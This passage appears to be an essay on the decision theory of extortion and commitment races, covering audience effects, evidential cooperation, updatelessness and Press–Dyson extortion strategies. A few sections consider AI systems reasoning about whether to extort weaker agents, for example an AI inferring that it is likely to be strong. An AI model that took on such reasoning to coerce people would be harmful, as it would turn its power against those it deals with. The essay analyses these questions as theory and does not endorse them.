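The race to commit might lead to restraint or to extortion. An agent that commits before it knows whether it will be strong or weak has the same reasons for restraint as Alice before the coin toss. An agent that already expects to be strong may hurry to commit to extorting others before they can commit to refusing.

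### Making an example of one target

So far Alice has dealt only with Bob. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong argues that extortion is far more effective when other targets are watching. If an extorter has twenty targets and one refuses, punishing that one shows the other nineteen that the threat is real. The extorter may even hope for one refusal, because punishing it could make all the others comply.

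With Alice's figures, she loses $550 on a refusal that she punishes and then collects $18,050 from nineteen payments, so she ends up $17,500 ahead. Once a target has refused, pressing the button costs her only $500 more than letting the matter drop, so it is worthwhile if it persuades even one more person to pay.

This is a serious problem for targets who rely on refusing. Alice might threaten Bob even if she is certain he won't pay. If she is going to threaten the other nineteen anyway, and punishing Bob makes each of them two percentage points more likely to pay, she gains $570 at a cost of $550. Armstrong contrasts this with brinksmanship, where a reputation for wrecking deals only makes other people less willing to offer them.

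Armstrong compares cases by the number of extorters and targets. With one extorter and one target, as when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other during the Cold War, neither side has an audience and no strategy is clearly best. With one extorter and many targets, as with a protection racket, extortion works well and is hard to resist. With many extorters and one target, the target has the stronger reason to build a reputation. A government that faces many terrorist groups should refuse their demands even if the consequences are severe, and no group gains by punishing it to impress other targets. One reader pointed out that France pays ransoms while Israel sends commandos, and attributed the difference to their histories and values.

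When there are many extorters and many targets, extorters want to show that they carry out threats, and targets want to show that they don't give in. Several outcomes can then be fairly stable, and an extorter may attack or spare a target for reasons that have nothing to do with that target.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, show in a formal model that two targets can be enough. An extorter faces them one after the other. A "tough" extorter always punishes refusals, while a "weak" one punishes them only when it is in her interest, and the targets don't know which kind she is. In the example of Alice's button, ignoring the cost of making threats, suppose the targets think there is a 1% chance that she is tough. The last target would pay at most $100, which is 1% of $10,000, because a weak extorter has no further reason to punish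 anyone.

If the first target refuses and a weak Alice does nothing, she reveals that she is weak and gets nothing from the last target. If she presses the button, the last target raises his estimate of the chance that she is tough to 5% and will pay $500, which just covers the cost of pressing. She is therefore indifferent, and in equilibrium she punishes some of the time. Counting both kinds of extorter, a refusal brings punishment 20% of the time, so the first target would pay up to 20% of $10,000, or $2,000.

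Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to Thomas Maloney, a corrupt Chicago judge. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that a judge who takes bribes has an incentive to give harsher sentences to defendants who don't pay, so that later defendants will. Judge Richard Posner doubted that Maloney's incentives had affected such cases. The model supports Ayres's claim about the incentive, even for a judge with a short career ahead and little reputation for toughness, though it can't show what Maloney did. It also allows for targets who always refuse, but the extorter sometimes punishes them, so their refusal doesn't protect them.

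Armstrong makes a similar point about plea bargaining in *Blackmail, continued*. He says American prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges to make them plead guilty to a lesser one, and occasionally make an example of someone who insists on a trial. If all defendants were updateless, they should all refuse to plead guilty, and prosecutors would stop making such threats. In a mixed population, even an updateless agent must sometimes give in. Readers replied that updateless defendants could safely refuse if they could prove they were updateless. But the prosecutor would also have to convince the other defendants that he could tell who was updateless, or they would refuse too, hoping for the same treatment.

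### The commitment in the weaker role

Those who favor restraint can reply that Alice's commitment is also a policy. Her copies will commit to punishing refusals too, so she has to weigh what she would lose as a target against what she would gain as an extorter.

This reply applies to an extorter with an audience. Suppose that Alice is equally likely to be the extorter or any of the twenty targets, and that everyone follows the same policy. If all the targets pay, the extorter gains $19,000 and the targets lose $20,000, so Alice's expected loss is about $48. If one target refuses and the extorter makes an example of him, the extorter still gains $17,500, but the targets lose $29,000 in total, and Alice's expected loss rises to about $548. Making an example of one target is what makes extortion so effective for the extorter, but it also makes the policy much worse for someone who might be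 in any of the twenty-one positions.

The Baron's case is closer. Armstrong's payoffs include no penalty for making the threat, so at even odds blackmail averages zero, the same as never blackmailing. If 1% of threats fail and the Baron then reveals the affair, the average falls to −1, and he should prefer not to blackmail.

Armstrong's audience argument doesn't directly answer this reply. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* claims that carrying out a threat is pointless when nobody else is around, but a footnote excludes acausal situations from at least that claim. Still, the reply has no force for a CDT agent. It also can't settle a race between two agents who reason differently, because neither agent's commitment is then a policy that the other adopts. And some extorters don't weigh policies at all. A reader of *Blackmail, continued* compared the typical prosecutor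 to a short script that threatens everyone and punishes anyone who refuses, regardless of what that person signals.

The reply may also not apply to an EDT or FDT agent. If the agents who could threaten Alice decide by a very different procedure, she can commit to extorting Bob without expecting them to extort her. Bob's safety would then depend on retaliation, or on convincing Alice before she commits that he won't pay.

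## How closely one agent's choice to extort is tied to other agents' choices

Both arguments for restraint fail if the other agents would do the same thing whatever Alice chose. With a single $1,000 payment at stake, the evidential argument works only if threatening Bob makes Carol at least 95 percentage points more likely to threaten Alice. The argument from role uncertainty needs just as strong a tie. Suppose that before the coin toss Bob adopts the same policy as Alice with probability *m*, and that targets always pay. Extorting gives her an average of ½ × 950 − ½ × 1,000*m*, and refraining gives her −½ × 1,000(1 − *m*). Refraining is better only if *m* is above 0.975, which again makes a difference of 95 percentage points. (This calculation is new, as are the others below about Alice, Bob and Carol.)

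Making Alice the more likely target doesn't help much. If she has only a 40% chance of getting the button, she has reason to refrain once Bob's choice is about 82% likely to match hers. But Bob then has a 60% chance of getting it, and he would do better by extorting even if their choices were certain to match. He has no reason to choose as she does, so she can't count on the match.

### From copies to near-copies

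*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) introduces the subject with the clearest case, a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code. Extortion is less symmetrical, even between copies. If Alice and Carol run the same program, Carol's target is a copy of herself, but Alice's target, Bob, is not a copy of Alice. The program could treat the two cases differently, for example by extorting everyone except its own copies.

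Small differences in the reasoning itself cause a deeper problem. Suppose Carol's procedure differs from Alice's in a few steps. FDT already has trouble saying what would follow if Alice's procedure gave an output it logically can't give, and here Alice must also ask what that output would mean for Carol's procedure. This is like asking which other sums would come out differently if 7 + 5 were 13, a question arithmetic gives us no way to answer. Nguyen and Aldred concede in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that FDT has no clear formalization, so nobody knows whether or how its logical connections extend from copies to near-copies. Their best guess is that FDT's proponents at least want it to recommend cooperating with a near-copy.

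*Operationalizing FDT* tries to fill the gap with a graph of which logical facts depend on which. An agent can work out such a graph from her uncertainty about the facts, but only if she doesn't already know them. If she does know them, she could rewind her beliefs to an earlier state, or use an earlier stage of an idealized reasoner that learns mathematics gradually. The post also considers measuring how much the arguments for two facts have in common, which would work even for facts she already knows. These methods might well give different answers about whether Carol's choice depends on Alice's, and the post's best formulation still relies on intuition at one step.

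EDT doesn't need such a graph, because it uses Alice's own estimates of how likely Carol is to extort her if Alice extorts and if Alice refrains. But Alice can compare only one of these estimates with what Carol does, because she can't both extort and refrain. So two agents could agree about everything they can observe and still disagree about how closely their choices are tied.

They could then go on extorting each other without either being proved wrong. Suppose Alice and Carol will each have one chance to extort the other, and both think they are 90% likely to choose alike. That is below the 97.5% threshold for refraining, so both extort, and each sees the other do what she expected. If the true likelihood were 99%, both should have refrained, but they couldn't learn this from what happened. Alice could refrain once as an experiment, but that would cost her $950, and the result may be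 poor evidence of what happens when she refrains in earnest.

Jim Buhler treats the tie between two decisions as all or nothing and asks how confident an agent must be that it exists. In the prisoner's dilemma that opens Buhler's *Appendix*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Alice should cooperate if she is more than one third sure that the tie exists. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the threshold lies between one third and one half, depending on what she expects the other player to do if there is no tie. That expectation doesn't matter when a player's payoff is the sum of what each player's action contributes to it. Extortion with successful threats works this way, since Alice's payoff is the $950 she gains if she extorts minus the $1,000 she loses if she is extorted. To refrain, she therefore has to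 be 95% sure (950/1,000) that Carol's decision is tied to hers.

### Extorting only some people

Few people could be that sure, and Alice can make the correlation look even weaker by describing her choice more narrowly. Her threat to Bob can be described as extorting someone, extorting someone weaker, or extorting someone weaker who reasons differently from her. Her decision about whether to extort at all may be correlated with the decisions of many other agents, including Carol, while a decision to extort only weaker agents who reason differently is correlated only with the decisions of agents considering the same narrow rule.

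Under EDT, Alice should consider how likely Carol is to extort her given everything Alice knows about her own decision, including how she reached it. She can't choose the description of her decision that suits her. If she threatened Bob on a Tuesday but would have done the same on a Wednesday, the day makes no difference. The way Bob reasons, however, may have affected her decision.

Suppose Alice adopts the rule "extort weaker agents who reason unlike me", and everyone who reasons as she does adopts it too. If Carol is one of them, she will spare Alice. If Carol isn't, Alice's decision is no evidence of what Carol will do. Either way, threatening Bob gives Alice no reason to expect a threat from Carol. The evidential argument therefore doesn't apply to this narrow rule, at least when agents divide neatly into those who reason alike and those who don't. It still applies to the rule "extort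 anyone weaker", because Carol could use that rule against Alice.

Real agents won't divide so neatly. If Alice spares only her near-twins, but her choices are also tied to those of agents less similar to her, then those agents will spare only their own near-twins and extort her. To be safe, she has to spare everyone whose choice is appreciably tied to hers, and they have to recognize that her choice is tied to theirs. Suppose ten stronger agents follow the narrow rule if and only if she does, and each has a probability *e* of classing her as a different sort of reasoner. If she adopts the rule, she should expect 10*e* more threats, each costing her $1,000, so the $950 from Bob isn't worth it if *e* is above 9.5%.

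Carol also has an incentive to make this mistake, since she gains $950 if she decides that Alice isn't like her. Alice has the same incentive to decide that Bob isn't like her. If Alice settles doubtful cases in her own favor, she should expect agents who reason as she does to settle them in their own favor too.

Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay on how to put ECL into practice, calls the general error "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following. The essay gives an example with two invented value systems. Most other cooperators share the practical priorities of the Straightforwardists, but few share those of the Complicatedists. The Straightforwardists decide that a crude rule, such as helping whatever benefits many value systems, is good enough, and expect others to be equally crude, which would suit the Straightforwardists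 very well. The Complicatedists worry about being left out, so they take extra care of rare value systems and expect the same care from others. Both groups are wrong about what others will do, because each chose its rule for reasons that apply only to its own position, and agents in other positions won't choose the same rule.

In another version, the Complicatedists put all their effort into a popular project that does nothing for their own values. They trust that whoever is best placed to help them will notice and do so. But they never check whether they are well placed to help some other rare value system, so they have no reason to expect anyone else to check either. Gloor presents this as a starting point for discussion and thinks it quite likely that parts of it are misguided.

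An extorter can superrationalize too. Alice may believe she is following the rule "spare those who reason as I do" when she really looked for any exception that would let her take Bob's money and still protect her. Others who do the same may find different exceptions. A rich agent might spare only people with more than $20,000, and a member of an old family might spare only other old families. Neither exception protects Alice, who has $10,000. These agents count toward the 9.5% just as those who misjudge how she reasons do.

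Nguyen and Aldred quote a different test from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggests that we have more reason to be kind to those who would have treated us kindly in the opposite position. This test depends on whether Bob would have spared Alice if he had held the button, not on how he reasons. He might have spared her simply because he thinks extortion is wrong, and the narrow rule would still let her extort him. But Christiano's test doesn't always settle what two agents will do. If each of them spares only those who would spare her, they may both refrain or both extort, and either outcome fits the test.

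### Agents in different positions

Agents also differ in ways they did not choose. Gloor lists how common their values are, how much they know about each other, what they are good at and how advanced their civilizations are. Because of these differences, the agents might not face the same decision. Gloor thinks the differences make cooperation messy but don't ruin it, because agents can share a procedure for choosing rules even if it recommends different actions to each of them. Gloor also warns that an agent needs to be especially confident in the whole idea before doing something that is neutral or bad by its own standards. Refraining from extortion is one such action, since sparing Bob costs Alice $950 and brings her nothing directly.

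In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers which actions correspond to each other when two agents face very different decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating obviously corresponds to cooperating. Finnveden proposes a way to identify corresponding actions in less obvious cases, and uses it to derive a formula for when two groups can make a deal that benefits both.

The answer can determine whether an agent should extort. Suppose Alice could take $1,000 from Bob, while Carol could take $5,000 from Alice. If Alice sparing Bob corresponds to Carol sparing Alice, then restraint costs Alice $950 and could save her $5,000, so she should refrain if it makes Carol more than 19 percentage points less likely to extort her. But sparing Bob may instead correspond to Carol giving up $950 for the sake of someone weaker. Carol would then demand $4,050 instead of $5,000, and Alice would save only the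 $950 she gave up, even if their choices were perfectly correlated.

The ties may also run in only one direction. Suppose A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's and C's is evidence about A's. Nguyen and Aldred currently think A should try to help C rather than B. A has no influence over C, but if each agent helps the one whose choice is evidence about its own, then B helps A, and A's choice is evidence that B will do so.

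For restraint from extortion, Alice's choice has to be evidence about Carol's, and Carol's has to be evidence about the choice of someone stronger, but neither tie has to hold in reverse. The second tie may be harder to find, because powerful agents often know a lot. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that a distant superintelligence might already know everything we do, which would leave it no influence over us. If Carol has likewise already seen many such decisions, she learns little about stronger agents from her own, and she has little reason to spare anyone.

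### Treutlein's model of cooperation under uncertainty

Treutlein's model represents all this uncertainty with a single set of beliefs. Many players live in separate universes, and each has a "type", which covers both its values and its circumstances. A player knows its own type and has beliefs about how common the other types are. Since there are so many players, what one of them achieves in its own universe hardly matters next to what all the others do elsewhere. With two types, a compromise benefits a player if

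*p* × (what it gains from each player of the other type who cooperates) > (1 − *p*) × (what it loses from each player of its own type who cooperates),

where *p* is the probability it assigns to any other player being of the other type. A player may also doubt whether others reason similarly enough to cooperate at all. Treutlein argues that such doubts can go into the same beliefs, so a player who thinks that few others are similar enough should expect little from a compromise.

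The gains shrink as *p* falls from one half, and reach zero when a player believes that everyone else is of its own type. How fast they shrink depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable as a player gets more of them. If the value of resources grows with their square root, the gains fall roughly with the square of *p*. If the value grows with their logarithm, the gains fall more slowly. Differences in belief can also prevent trade, even when both types would benefit from it.

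The model's reasoning is easy to adapt to encounters between extorters and targets, although the model isn't about them. Suppose there are two groups with different goals, and dollars measure progress toward either goal. If both groups stop extorting each other, Alice's group saves $1,000 for each threat it would have received and gives up $950 for each it would have made. The agreement benefits her group if it makes less than about 51.3% of the threats. Now suppose each group believes it makes 55% of the threats. Each expects to lose 0.55 × 950 − 0.45 × 1,000 = $72.50 per threat by agreeing, so both go on extorting, although stopping would save the two groups a combined $50 per threat. They can't both be right, but both could hold this belief, because an agent may well take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common.

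Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a "dependency equilibrium" to describe what such agents might settle on. This is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each player does as well as possible, given what its own action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium can be one too. At even odds, universal restraint is better for everyone than everyone extorting and everyone paying, so it can also be a dependency equilibrium. But if the players think their choices are independent, the only equilibria are the ordinary ones. The model therefore shows that restraint is consistent with rational choice if the players believe their decisions are tied closely enough, but it doesn't show whether they should believe this.

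A close correlation between agents' choices doesn't necessarily rule out threats, either. A bargaining solution needs a "disagreement point", the outcome if the players don't compromise. One candidate is the "threat point", where each player chooses its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein doubts that coercion should matter in ECL, where nobody explicitly threatens anyone, but doesn't exclude it, because distant agents may still reason as if they were bargaining. The resulting compromise can be worse than an ordinary equilibrium and still be a dependency equilibrium. Highly correlated agents might therefore agree on terms that reward whoever could do the most damage.

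Treutlein also asks whether part of the group could do better by leaving the compromise. Universal restraint is vulnerable to this. If Alice and Carol in effect adopt the narrow rule together, sparing each other but both extorting Bob, each of them gains $950 and he loses $2,000. Bob can prevent this only if he has something to offer or withhold, or can convince them that he won't pay.

### Do agents with opposed values choose alike?

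An extorter and a target usually want different things. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni thinks this gives humans and early AI systems a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation should change what they do, and that these doubts probably extend to superintelligences.

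Jim Buhler makes a similar argument in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though Buhler credits DiGiovanni with the better version and may no longer hold every view in the piece. For two agents' decisions to be tied, both agents must accept a suitable decision theory, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually share ancestry, and they have only rarely evolved separately toward the same form. Buhler thinks ties between decisions likewise come mostly from shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape what agents value.

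In Buhler's example, Alice before lunch is clearly more likely to choose as Alice does after lunch than is a randomly chosen believer in superrationality elsewhere in the universe. But even that correlation is fragile, since people may respond differently to the same argument depending on their mood or on who presents it. Buhler concludes that the agents whose choices are correlated with Alice's either roughly share her values or have values she can't predict. In both cases she has little reason to act differently because of them.

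This weakens the version of the evidential argument that relies on distant agents, which applies only if Alice has goals they can affect. An agent who shares such a goal has no reason to extort her, because moving $1,000 from one supporter of the goal to another does nothing to advance it and wastes $50. Her potential extorters are the agents with other goals, and on DiGiovanni's view her choice is much weaker evidence of what they will do. If she decides to extort, she should mainly expect more extortion by agents who share her goals.

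How much stronger the ties to her own side must be before she should extort depends on how often threats fail. The following figures assume that agents who share her goals are extorters as often as they are targets, and that extorters carry out every refused threat:

| Threats that fail | Extorter's average gain | Target's average loss | Alice should extort if ties to her own side are stronger by a factor of |
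|---|---|---|---|
| None | $950 | $1,000 | 1.05 |
| 1% | $935 | $1,090 | 1.2 |
| 10% | $800 | $1,900 | 2.4 |
| 35% | $425 | $4,150 | 9.8 |
| 50% | $200 | $5,500 | 27.5 |

"Much more correlated" could easily mean a factor of ten. Alice would then have an evidential reason to refrain only if more than a third of threats failed.

The objection has less force against selfish agents. If Alice and Carol each want money only for themselves, they can be alike in every respect and still want to take each other's money, so their choices may be highly correlated even though their interests conflict. But a selfish Alice has nothing to lose from extortion in distant galaxies, so a large universe can't make up for a weak correlation between her choice and other agents' choices. The evidential argument gives her a reason to refrain only if enough stronger agents nearby reason as she does. It is therefore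 hard to find an agent who is both closely correlated with her potential extorters and exposed to a great many of them.

Nguyen and Aldred offer the best available reply. They accept that agents with different values and options may not have corresponding actions to choose from, but argue that all of them could consider the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with in this way. They are optimistic that this idea is natural, that agents can commit to it, and that agents deciding whether to commit are in fairly similar positions. If they are right, Alice's commitment is evidence that others have made it too, even if one agent has a button and another doesn't. The commitment would forbid most extortion among these agents, since extortion destroys value overall.

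They also suggest that even if an agent's choice is tied only to the choices of a narrow group, that group's values may be roughly representative of a much larger one. Buhler rejects this, arguing that only a few paths lead agents to reason like Alice, and that those paths probably shaped their values as well.

A commenter on their post describes the abstract commitment as a major crux for ECL and finds it somewhat plausible, but isn't convinced. Intending to do something doesn't ensure that your future self will do it. When the future self faces a concrete choice that would help others but leave him worse off, he knows he is making a new decision. That decision may be evidence only about people in similar concrete situations, not about those who made the original commitment. He could try to bind himself in cruder ways, such as living among people with other values until he comes to care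 about them. But the more specific the method, the fewer agents are choosing whether to adopt it.

Alice faces Bob with the button in her hand. If she treats what to do as an open question, her choice is evidence about what other agents who face someone weaker will choose, and some of those agents may have no one stronger to fear.

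## Whether an agent should ignore what it knows about its own power

Once Alice has the button, Bob can no longer extort her. According to the argument from role uncertainty, she should decide as though he still might. This gives her a reason to hold back only if her starting beliefs, or "prior", put her chance of being the extorter below about 0.513. If her prior already included her strength, the argument gives her no reason to hold back. So she needs to know which prior to use.

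### Paying for what might have been

The usual test case for such questions is counterfactual mugging, which Barnett calls the Curious Benefactor. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after tails. Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying after tails by stipulating that you will never meet Omega again, that you had no chance to commit yourself beforehand, and that there is no parallel world worth caring about in which the coin landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950.

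Alice's position after her own toss is similar, but the prior matters much more in her case. You should pay Omega if your prior gave heads a chance of more than about 1%, so almost any prior will do. Alice should refrain only if her prior gave her at least a 48.7% chance of being the target. A small change in her starting beliefs can therefore reverse her policy. (These two thresholds are new calculations, as are the later figures about Alice and Bob.)

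The main defense of paying, like that of refusing blackmail, is that you should keep a commitment you would have wanted to make. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this as something like cooperating with your past self.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more ordinary example. A lottery is down to its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. While you are out, a neighbor buys one for you, and it loses. Two readers thought you would owe him $100. Others raised two points that don't apply to Omega: the neighbor might have handed over the prize whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket, and staying on good terms with him is worth something anyway.

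Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a more formal version of this defense in *Understanding Trust*. They prove that an updateless agent who chooses her whole policy at once, unlike a CDT or EDT agent, never strictly prefers to rewrite herself. For any policy that involves rewriting herself, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it, and the two are worth the same if payoffs depend only on outward behavior.

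Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because no realistic agent can work out its entire policy at once. Their theorem for an agent that decides one situation at a time needs stronger assumptions. The agent must be able to tell how good a later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, like a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before finding it.

The theorem shows only that an updateless agent is content with whatever policy is best according to her prior, and that policy may be extortion. So even if the theorem held for real agents, it wouldn't imply that Alice should refrain.

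### When an updateless agent should use what she knows

An updateless agent can sometimes act on what she has learned. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses first. Omega asks for $10 after heads, and after tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid. If Omega considers only what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega considers how likely you were to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of which ones you saw.

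The same distinction applies to extortion. Suppose practice tosses suggest that Alice has a 60% chance of getting the button, and she then gets it. If Bob would have done whatever she does after exactly those tosses, a policy of extorting after them gains her $170 on average, so she should extort. But if Bob's chance of extorting her would have matched her overall chance of extorting him, regardless of the practice tosses, she should treat the coin as fair and refrain.

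So the information Alice may use depends partly on which of her choices are correlated with other agents' choices. If the only agents who choose as she does also have good reason to think they are strong, she can take her own strength into account. She is justified in ignoring it only if her choice is also correlated with the choices of agents who had no such evidence, and those agents resemble her less.

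### Power that could not have been otherwise

An agent's power may follow from facts that, unlike the result of a coin flip, could not have been different, such as which algorithms are efficient. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* gives an example. A paperclip-maximizing machine controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Omega gave it control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, a staple-maximizing machine would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

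The staple machine now asks the paperclip machine to hand over its universe. It points out that both would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. The paperclip machine would have preferred a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips to a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. But it has checked the digit and knows that handing over control will get it no paperclips.

Dai asks whether a machine that should ignore the millionth digit of pi should also ignore the first digit, or the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. One reader answered that the winner should keep everything, because the loser has nothing to offer a machine that knows it has won. The counterargument was that if the machine could have rewritten itself before it was able to compute the digit, it would have made itself hand over control. The reader changed position more than once, and both sides admitted they were confused.

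Dai also gives a practical version, in which two people are building an AI system to serve both their goals. They could fix the weight of each goal now, before they know whose goals the system will be able to achieve more efficiently, or let the system set the weights later, when it knows. Fixing the weights now is like choosing before the toss, but they may look badly wrong once it is known whose goals are easier to achieve.

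An AI system deciding whether to extort others might face the same problem. If it can work out from physics and computer science that systems like it usually end up strong, it must ignore some of what it knows about those subjects to believe it might have been weak. This is much harder to justify than ignoring the result of a coin toss.

### Which facts to set aside

If Alice tries to solve the problem by going back to an earlier state of mind, she has to choose which one. As a child she knew less about her prospects, but she probably also believed many things that were false. The argument requires her to forget that she has the button, yet remember that buttons exist, that either person might get one, and that Bob reasons as she does. She may never have held exactly those beliefs, in which case she can't recover them from memory. She has to construct them, and she needs some principle for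 deciding which beliefs to include.

It's tempting to think that more ignorance always favors restraint, but it doesn't. Suppose that Alice is a poor woman from a powerful town. Poor people there have a 45% chance of getting the button when paired with an outsider, the town's residents as a whole have a 55% chance, and people in general have a 50% chance. If everyone follows the same policy and all targets pay, her answer depends on how much she sets aside:

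| What Alice takes into account | Her chance of being the extorter | Average result of extorting | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has the button | 100% | +$950 | Extort |
| She is poor and from the powerful town | 45% | −$122.50 | Refrain |
| She is from the powerful town | 55% | +$72.50 | Extort |
| Neither | 50% | −$25 | Refrain |

The best policy changes every time she forgets something, and updatelessness alone doesn't determine how much she should forget. She could therefore stop at the third row if she wanted to extort, or go on to the fourth if she wanted to refrain.

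Alice also can't learn everything first and then decide what to disregard. If she bases that decision on everything she has learned, she isn't choosing as someone who didn't know it, and if she doesn't, she is following her old beliefs, however poor they were. Demski and colleagues see a related problem for any agent with limited computing power. Before it has had time to think, its beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best by those beliefs is close to arbitrary.

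Different priors can also make agents commit to policies that clash. Suppose most extorters predict Bob perfectly and threaten him only if he would pay, but a few reckless ones threaten everyone and punish every refusal. If Bob initially believes that 5% of extorters are reckless, refusing costs him $500 on average and paying costs $1,000, so he commits to refusing. If he believes that 20% are, refusing costs $2,000, so he commits to paying. Alice may start out believing that most targets pay, and so commit to threatening everyone. If she meets Bob after he has committed to refusing, he loses $10,000 and she loses $550, although each followed the policy that looked best given their own prior. They might have avoided this by learning about each other before committing, but in a commitment race each has an incentive not to.

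### Partial updatelessness

Recent proposals are meant to keep some of the benefits of commitment without binding an agent to a bad prior. Macé, Clifton and SMK (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish learning which of several known possibilities is true from thinking of a new possibility. An open-minded agent doesn't update when she learns which known possibility is true. When she thinks of a new one, she works out what her prior should have been if she had thought of it at the start, and then follows the policy that looks best under that prior.

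They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can either swerve or keep going. One driver faces an opponent who predicts her perfectly. Her best policy is to keep going whatever happens, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the opponent keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. A closed-minded agent would stick to her policy and crash, while an open-minded one would ask how likely she should have thought crazy drivers were, and swerve if that probability was high enough.

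A sane opponent can exploit this by driving on just to make her consider that some drivers are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from her revised prior. They prefer that she follow the policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit her.

On this view, getting the button gives Alice no reason to change her policy, because she always knew that she might get it. But if she had never considered that somebody might have rigged the toss in favor of rich people like her, she should revise her prior when this occurs to her, and she might then decide to extort. Similarly, an agent who had always taken her superiority for granted might realize that someone like Carol could exist, and decide to refrain from extortion. Open-mindedness still leaves both agents to work out what their priors should have been.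 Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting priors as an input to their model.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an overview page on LessWrong last edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The latest proposal it lists is Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025). Demski begins with a machine that thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and that will soon be able to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world matters, the machine should find out which one humans value and fill the universe with it, for an average of 95.

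But suppose that humans care about whatever they value just as much in the world that might have been. Always making rainbows then yields 100 on average, while making whatever humans turn out to value yields 95. An updateless machine would therefore make only rainbows, even after overwhelming evidence that humans want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. No hypothesis can end up worse off than if the machine had updated. The result is equivalent to using a "fair" prior in place of the machine's "honest" one. One weakness is that if two hypotheses value exact opposites, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero. The method then ranks a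 policy that benefits all the other hypotheses no higher than the fallback.

Demski doesn't apply the method to extortion, but it would lead Alice to extort. Suppose the two hypotheses are that Alice has the button and that Bob has it, and the fallback is for whoever has it to extort. Compared with the fallback, restraint would leave Alice $1,000 better off if Bob has the button but $950 worse off if she has it. The method would therefore rule out restraint, because it leaves her worse off under one of the hypotheses.

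The answer changes if she treats the toss as part of a single hypothesis, with even odds of either result. Restraint then gains her $25 on average, so she refrains. But she may also be unsure what the odds should have been. If one reasonable prior gives her a 50% chance of the button and another gives her 60%, restraint gains $25 under the first and loses $170 under the second, so she again rejects it. Unless she can offset that loss with some other gain under the second prior, she will refrain only if restraint is the better choice under every prior she takes seriously. The method protects an agent from the worst consequences of a bad prior, but it also makes restraint harder to justify.

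### What happens when extorters meet each other

A different line of research shows that much can depend on whether extorters ever face each other. It concerns repeated games in which strategies spread because they earn more, so it isn't evidence about logical correlation. "Extortion" there also has the milder meaning of forcing an unequal split of the gains from cooperation, rather than threatening to leave someone worse off than the default.

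The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) discovered these strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An extorter looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability shown here:

| Previous round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change from previous round | (Her points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1) |
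|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares her chance of cooperating with what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because otherwise her rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it must average zero too. The extorter's average gain above 1 point is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns him about 1.91 points a round and the extorter about 3.73.

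If two such extorters meet, each forces her own gain above the 1 point from mutual defection to be three times the other's. If one gains *x*, the other must gain 3*x*, and the first must then gain 9*x*. This is possible only if *x* is zero, so each gets 1 point. Two cooperators would get 3 each.

This limits how far extortion can spread. In a large population of extorters, everyone earns 1 point a round, while a newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013) studied how such strategies evolve and found that extortion isn't stable in reasonably large populations, although it can help cooperation get started. Extortion persists in very small populations. In a population of two, for example, an extorter never meets another extorter and always does better than her partner.

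Extortion does particularly well when the members of one population play only against those of another, as with parasites and their hosts. Extorters then never face each other, and their opponents gradually learn to cooperate because that is their best response. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that the population that evolves more slowly benefits, since the other one adapts to it.

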